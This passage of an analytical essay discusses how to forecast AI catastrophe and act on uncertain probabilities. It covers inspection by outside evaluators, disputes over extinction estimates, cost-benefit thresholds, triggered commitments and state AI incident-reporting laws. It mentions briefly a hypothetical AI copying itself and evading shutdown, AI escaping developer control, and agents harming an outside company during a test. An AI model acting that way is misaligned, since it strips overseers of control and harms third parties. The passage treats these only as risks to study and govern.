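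With forecasters like these, the final probability might depend on whether a sceptic or a concerned person arrived last. Averaging the last several forecasts, as Srinivasan and colleagues recommend, would reduce the role of luck, but the result would still depend on who took part. Ordinary prediction markets need almost the same assumptions to guarantee honesty. However, unlike traders in a self-resolving market, their traders eventually lose money if they all make the same mistake.

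There is little practical evidence on whether self-resolving markets work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate. Its prices correctly predicted 75% of the results, but the replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. This doesn't show that self-resolving markets work, because the traders had expected to be paid for being right. The survey compares an ordinary market that is known to settle on its own price to a bubble, since its shares are worth only what the next trader thinks they are worth. Srinivasan and colleagues use random closing and flat fees to try to prevent this, but they call tests with real people the most important next step.

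### Inspectors who see what the public can't

Some of the most useful evidence about AI is confidential, but an outside inspector can examine it and publish a conclusion. METR did this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. METR had access to the company's internal data, but readers can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

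When the *AI 2027* team gave earlier dates in November, it relied on METR, which relied on data from Anthropic. Someone who accepts those dates is therefore relying on all three.

The case for secrecy can be even stronger. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed, after a US government briefing, that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

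The companies and the agency also said they saw no immediate threat. That reassurance is as hard for the public to check as the warning, and anyone who trusts the agency on one has the same reason to trust it on the other.

An inspector's agreement adds more if the inspector would have objected to a false claim. In Goldman's calculation with two experts, a second endorsement is worth nothing if it would have come whether or not the claim was true. The British agency's confirmation is strong evidence if its mathematicians worked through the method themselves, but it adds little if they mainly relied on the American briefing. METR gave some sign of independence when it said that Anthropic's risk report in August had understated the acceleration. An inspector who simply deferred to the company wouldn't have said so, although a company may not object much to a finding that its AI is advancing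 quickly.

Inspection shifts the need for trust from the forecaster to the inspector. This helps because an inspector can build a track record on questions whose answers become known. If the companies publish their cryptographic methods once it is safe, other mathematicians can check whether the agency was right. Other evaluators can repeat METR's tests on AI models that are open to the public. Anthropic could also let a second inspector see the redacted evidence, or release it once it would no longer help competitors, so that the public could check the inspection later.

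An inspector with one checkable finding every quarter would need about four years to build such a record, since it took an average of 16 results to tell a skilled forecaster from an unskilled one in the earlier example. A good record on published cases might also be weak evidence of the inspector's reliability on confidential ones, where the company decides what the inspector sees.

Even a perfect inspector with access to Anthropic's confidential files could report only on what exists now, so their report couldn't settle a forecast for 2100. Inspection is more useful for settling proxy questions. The best question in the adversarial collaboration, for example, resolves according to what METR or a similar group concludes. A sceptic who doesn't trust the inspectors would have no reason to raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, even if those inspectors reported finding the abilities.

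A negative finding should lower a forecast more when the inspectors could see more. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI system can copy itself and evade shutdown. If inspectors with full access would always detect this, a report that they found nothing lowers the chance to zero. If limited access means they would detect it only half the time, the same report lowers the chance to 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. A negative report based on limited access should therefore reassure the concerned group less than the group's 2023 answers imply.

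## Whether and how to act on probabilities that cannot be scored

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should decide what to do about AI without using probabilities of extinction at all. Their argument has five premises:

1. Nothing similar has happened before, so nobody can estimate the probability from past cases.
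2. Nobody has a theory reliable enough to calculate it.
3. Forecasters therefore have to guess, and their guesses differ by a factor of 100 or more.
4. The guesses are probably too high.
5. Governments must justify costly rules to the people who have to obey them, and a guess is not a justification.

Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus and used to work at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in August 2024 with *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*.

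### No similar cases and no theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Choosing different records might change the estimate by a fifth or so, which an insurer can tolerate. To estimate the risk from AI, people have suggested using the extinction of other species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

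Hickman answers that governments already face large risks for which there is no good set of past cases. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, but officials still have to judge whether a crisis could turn nuclear. Forecasters can also give useful warning of an unusual event. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when some commentators were still saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. But those forecasters could follow Russian troop movements, and they learned within three months whether the invasion would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, but they think extinction caused by AI is much less like past events than an invasion is.

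Even plentiful data may not help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, which found that the frequency of attacks fell very regularly as the death toll rose. Extending that trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years. But the data cover only a thousandfold range in the number of deaths, and the trend would have to hold over a further ten-millionfold range. If the trend curved slightly downwards, the chance could be a thousand times lower. Someone who wants to prove that a risk is tiny therefore has the same difficulty as someone who wants to prove that it is large.

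Asteroids are an exception because scientists have a theory as well as data. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no equivalent, since the unknowns include what engineers will invent and how governments will respond.

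In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor return to the example of asteroids. Early that year, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it may really be zero and research could show whether it is. They consider a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. But a risk that is speculative in this sense can still deserve attention, just as astronomers kept measuring YR4 because it might have hit.

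Reassuring forecasts depend on theories too. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that companies will test AI systems in less important settings before trusting them with consequential decisions, and that systems that take instructions too literally will fail those tests. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts somewhat against this, because OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company during a test. But people discovered the problem before giving those agents control of anything more important.

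Breaking a forecast into steps can also give false comfort. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he thought Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. According to titotal, Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the connections between stages, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. With a 70% chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance would have been 12%. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of six doubtful steps towards an AI catastrophe could make the same mistake.

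### Guesses that differ a hundredfold

In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters put it so low that Narayanan and Kapoor could not tell it from zero on the published graph. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, for example that an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

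Some of the spread may come from how people tend to answer when asked for a probability. Titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and doesn't want to sound overconfident, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's modest-sounding answer is about 700 times too high.

However, Hickman points out that people who dislike probabilities still make claims about the future, such as Kapoor's description of the risk as "not urgent or serious". Listeners can interpret such words very differently. Philip Tetlock says in the Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He adds that high-status experts have little reason to be more exact, because they could lose status if a number proved wrong.

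Narayanan and Kapoor reply that officials misunderstand numbers as well. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. But they could object only because she gave a number. If she had called the risk "modest", nobody would have known how much she disagreed with other optimists. A probability can reveal a disagreement even if it is a poor estimate of the risk.

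### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect exaggeration. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Forecasting as a hobby also attracts people who already worry about extinction. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for imposing the story that AI could destroy humanity.

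Other biases lower the estimates. Titotal mentions assuming that the future will be like the present and wanting to avoid distressing information. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such reasons but find them less persuasive. They also leave these reasons out of their essay because only high estimates are being used to argue for restrictions. That is a view about who should have to prove their case, and it isn't evidence on whether the estimates are too high. Judging by the earlier calculation with 60,000 questions, a habit of dismissing small risks can also go unnoticed for a very long time.

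They also argue that unsure forecasters should choose the higher end of their range, because the log score so heavily penalizes wrongly dismissing a risk. More precisely, according to a footnote to the essay, the score rewards forecasters for reporting the mean. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the mean is 2.8%, even though half of the possibilities are 0.1% or lower.

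The mean is the right figure for weighing costs against benefits because it determines the expected loss, so officials shouldn't adjust it as they would a biased estimate. Its main weakness is that it depends heavily on how likely the forecaster thinks the worst case is. If the 10% possibility had a 5% chance of being right instead of 25%, with the remaining 95% split equally among the other possibilities, the mean would fall to about 0.9%.

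### Who has to justify what

The last premise, held by Narayanan and Kapoor, is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it should be able to explain why to the people who would have benefited, and a forecaster's estimate of 3% is a weak explanation.

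A reader who commented on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Hickman asks by how much restrictions would increase it. A prediction about the effect of a law is also a forecast, and needs the same support as a forecast of the risk itself.

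Doing nothing is also a policy, and *Radical Optionality*, a paper on governing AI under uncertainty, warns that "delay carries its own risks". A government that lets a company build a dangerous system is relying on the belief that the company can control it, a belief that reasonable people can also reject. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that stopping people from doing something requires a stronger reason than leaving them alone. That is convincing when people risk only their own lives or money, but less so when they put everyone else at risk. This is why governments require approval for nuclear power stations and new medicines before anyone has been harmed.

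In May 2026 the two developed their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it:

- acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated
- restricts people who would not cause the harm directly
- bypasses the normal process of making laws.

The more of these features a measure has, they argue, the stronger its justification must be. In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence, according to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*. The ban would address a harm that has not been demonstrated, but through an ordinary bill in Congress. Whether it restricts the wrong people depends on the threat. If a criminal used AI to make a weapon, the developer would only have supplied a tool, but if an AI system escaped its developer's control,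 nobody would be more directly responsible than the developer. By this test, a rule against loss of control needs less justification in one respect than a rule against misuse, although the harm is more speculative.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to favor measures that would help whether the risk is large or small, including research, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They also recommend building resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen orders better, which would help against biological weapons whether or not anyone used AI to design them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that limiting access to powerful AI would achieve much, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

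The disagreement over policy has narrowed in some ways. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Asterisk magazine, 2025), the two camps made joint, checkable predictions that AI would reach the top of existing tests by 2028 but still fail at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. Both camps also favour transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, according to *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

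### When the size of the risk matters

A dispute about probability matters only if it would change what someone should do. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss *L*, its probability is *p*, and a measure would remove a share *r* of that probability. The measure is worth its cost *C* if

*C* < *r* × *p* × *L*

Here are the limits for a measure that removes a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The last column values *L* at $8,000 trillion, or $1 million for each of 8 billion people, only to illustrate the scale.

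| Estimate | Risk | Highest acceptable cost | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, upper quartile | 12% | 1.2% of *L* | $96 trillion |
| Experts, median | 3% | 0.3% of *L* | $24 trillion |
| Superforecasters, upper quartile | 1% | 0.1% of *L* | $8 trillion |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 0.038% of *L* | $3 trillion |
| Experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | 0.025% of *L* | $2 trillion |
| Someone who says one in a million | 0.0001% | 0.00001% of *L* | $800 million |

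The median expert and the median superforecaster would disagree about the measure only if it cost between 0.038% and 0.3% of *L*. Both would accept it below that range and reject it above. The groups also overlap, since the most sceptical quarter of experts would pay less than the median superforecaster.

Cheap measures can therefore be worth their cost even to people who disagree about the risk. A law that cost $10 billion would be worthwhile to the median superforecaster if it removed only about 0.03% of the risk. But for someone who puts the risk at one in a million, the expected loss is $8 billion, so the law would not be worth its cost even if it removed all of the risk. The median expert and the median superforecaster are more likely to disagree about an expensive ban. If a ban removed half the risk and cost 1% of *L*, perhaps because people lost medicines and other benefits, the expert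 would accept it and the superforecaster would reject it, since the most they would accept is 1.5% and 0.19% of *L* respectively.

The share *r* may matter more than *p*. The two medians differ by a factor of about eight, but people disagree about whether some measures would reduce the risk at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make a catastrophe more likely by creating single points of failure. If an official thinks such a policy has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, the expected cut is 2%, and every limit in the table falls to a fifth of its value. If the chances were equal, the expected cut would be zero and the policy would not be worth any cost.

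The value of *L* causes a different problem, because some people count everyone who might ever live, which makes the loss so large that almost any measure passes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward justifies believing in God. An infinite *L* also makes the rule useless for choosing between measures, since they all have infinite value. A finite *L* avoids this, but its size depends on a moral judgement that forecasting can't settle.

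Applying the rule also requires an estimate of the risk without the measure. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for the Earth. If people are certain to deflect it, the chance of disaster is about zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. Similarly, if forecasters give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to act, their forecasts may support taking action. The tournament medians don't distinguish these forecasters from those who think AI would be safe without government action.

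Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) recommends spending most time and energy on more urgent AI risks, while making sure policymakers understand existential risk. This is reasonable if informing policymakers takes little effort and the other risks are larger or easier to reduce. The recommendation doesn't settle whether to adopt a measure that costs 0.1% of *L*.

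### What a false alarm costs

If a precaution is cheap enough, people should take it even when the chance of disaster is only 10%. Nine times out of ten, the disaster won't come, and the warning will look like a false alarm. In the road-salting experiment, a frost on an unsalted road cost five times as much as salting, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. When the chance was just above 20%, salting was the right decision even though it would be unnecessary nearly four times out of five.

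A listener who understood this would hardly blame the person who gave the warning. Real audiences may be harsher, as the students in that experiment were, although the results of the tornado studies differed on how much false alarms affect behaviour.

Losing credibility matters because it makes later warnings less effective. If 60% of people act on a warning of a 10% danger, and acting protects them completely, the warning prevents 6% of the possible loss on average. If each false alarm also permanently lowers the share who will act by five percentage points, the 90% chance of a false alarm reduces the loss prevented by each later warning of the same kind by an average of 0.45 percentage points (0.9 × 5% × 10%). It would take more than 13 later warnings for the total reduction to exceed the 6% prevented by this one. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a forecaster should not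 stay silent about a serious danger just to protect a reputation, though frequent warnings about minor dangers are harder to defend.

Warnings that AI could cause extinction may also damage the credibility of people who did not give them. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, compares these warnings to the alarm about Covid, which came from different experts. If the extinction warnings seem to have been wrong, people may stop listening to others who warn about AI and computer security.

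Dates and vague wording make this more likely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to TheWrap. Even if that meant only a 10% chance, people who remember the date but not the word "could" will think the prediction failed if humanity survives the decade. Someone who states a probability can at least point to it afterwards, and the experiments by Gaertig and Simmons suggest that giving one does little to reduce trust.

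People who offer reassurance have an advantage when disaster is unlikely. If the true chance is 10%, someone who says that nothing will happen will be right nine times out of ten, although following that advice could be a serious mistake. Even the Brier score, where lower is better, hardly separates this forecaster from one who says 10%. Their expected scores are 0.10 and 0.09.

### Commitments that wait for a sign

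The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by an international group of experts first published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to reduce the risk.

One response is a triggered commitment, in which a government or company decides now what it will do if AI systems show a particular ability, such as copying themselves and evading shutdown. People can agree on such a plan even if they disagree about whether AI systems will ever show that ability.

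The cost rule can show how much agreement this might create. Suppose a warning sign would appear in time in 50% of the cases where a catastrophe was coming, and would also appear in 5% of the cases where it wasn't. The measure again removes a tenth of the risk:

| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 3% | 0.38% |
| Chance that the sign appears | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Risk after the sign, by Bayes' rule | 24% | 3.7% |
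| Highest acceptable cost now | 0.3% of *L* | 0.038% of *L* |
| Highest acceptable cost after the sign | 2.4% of *L* | 0.37% of *L* |

The superforecaster would pay about ten times as much after the sign appeared as now. The two would disagree about adopting a measure today that cost 0.2% of *L*, but both could promise to adopt it if the sign appeared. The promise would also have a fairly low expected cost, since both think the sign probably won't appear.

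The obvious objection is that the sign may come too late. In this example, it does so half the time. Acting now protects people in those cases too, so it is better than waiting if

*C* × (1 − *s*) < *r* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

where *s* is the chance that the sign appears and *d* is the chance that it comes in time if a catastrophe is on the way. For the expert, acting now is better if the measure costs less than 0.16% of *L*. If the sign would come in time in only 10% of cases, that figure rises to 0.28%, and there is almost no reason to wait for it. For the superforecaster in the original example, acting now is better only below 0.02% of *L*. So a trigger suits expensive measures, and it is a poor excuse for delaying cheap ones.

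How often the sign would come in time depends partly on how fast AI improves. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself, with each version helping to build a better one. If so, there may be little time between a worrying test result and a dangerous system. A trigger is also of little use if the agency that must respond has no staff. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee such systems, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

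Sceptics are also watching for AI that can do AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization that will regularly test whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to provide early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic points the other way. Both camps could accept a trigger based on AI doing AI research, but they would have to agree beforehand which test counts and have someone outside the AI company judge the result. A company can redefine its own thresholds, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its framework.

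Acting on forecasts of nearer events could give people more time to prepare. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* gives the example of promising to release $100 million for defence once an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a donor gives that a 1% chance, the expected cost of the promise is only $1 million. The donor could instead release the money in stages, as a trusted forecast of such an attack reached 5%, 50% and 75%. Forecasters can build a record on cyberattacks much faster than on extinction, so the donor would have some evidence about whom to trust. But people who wanted the money would have a reason to push the forecast up, and those who wanted to avoid paying would have a reason to push it down.

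Choosing the triggers is hard because people who disagree about AI also disagree about which signs matter. In *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* (2025), Hickman suggests that one person write down the steps behind a forecast and let others put their own probabilities on each step. They might then notice a sign they had overlooked, even if they thought it unlikely.

### Laws that create feedback

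Some American states now require AI companies to produce evidence that forecasters could use. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws apply to large companies that develop the most advanced AI.

| State | What companies must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
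| New York (RAISE Act) | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Have an independent audit every year | From 2028 |

These laws don't depend on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction. They also restrict companies much less than a ban would, and legislatures passed them in the normal way, so they have few of the features that Narayanan and Kapoor call extraordinary. If the reports are published, forecasters on both sides can predict how many incidents companies will report next year and how serious they will be. The results would arrive within about a year, and the recorded predictions would show who had expected them.

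The deadlines matter more for responding to an incident than for judging forecasters. A report within 72 hours may let another company close the same security hole before an AI system uses it again. For a track record, whether the public ever sees a report matters much more than whether it takes three days or 15. If reports stay with a regulator, the public is like people who hear a tornado siren and never learn whether a tornado touched down.

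Companies may also fail to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the state laws may be poorly suited to events like the Hugging Face attack. The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reports and lets European regulators share the information with American ones, but LawAI sees important limits in that reporting requirement too. It cites two more incidents from May and June 2026 that became known only later, one of them a breach of an Australian government health portal. The penalties may do little to make companies report. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue.

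Annual audits may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, so companies have about a year and a half before audits begin. Under the *AI 2027* team's current forecast, AI could replace human researchers at a leading company before the first audit. A legislature that waits for a warning sign before drafting a law could face a similar delay.

Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects more broadly that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes policies far too mild for the danger he describes. He warns of a catastrophe for civilization but would start with transparency laws such as those in California and New York, so that the evidence can guide stricter rules later. By the cost rule, someone who thinks the risk is high should support cheap reporting laws and also some expensive measures, without waiting for the reports.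 Starting with reporting laws makes more sense for someone who is unsure which expensive measures would work, since reports can improve the estimate of *r* as well as *p*.

Reporting laws should appeal to sceptics as well, because they make a year with no reported incidents stronger evidence for the sceptics' view. Suppose the chance of a serious incident each year is 50% if the concerned view is right and 10% if the sceptical view is right. If companies report every incident, a year with no reports favours the sceptical view by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1, and three such years favour it by about 6 to 1. If companies report only a fifth of incidents, three years with no reports favour it by only about 1.3 to 1.
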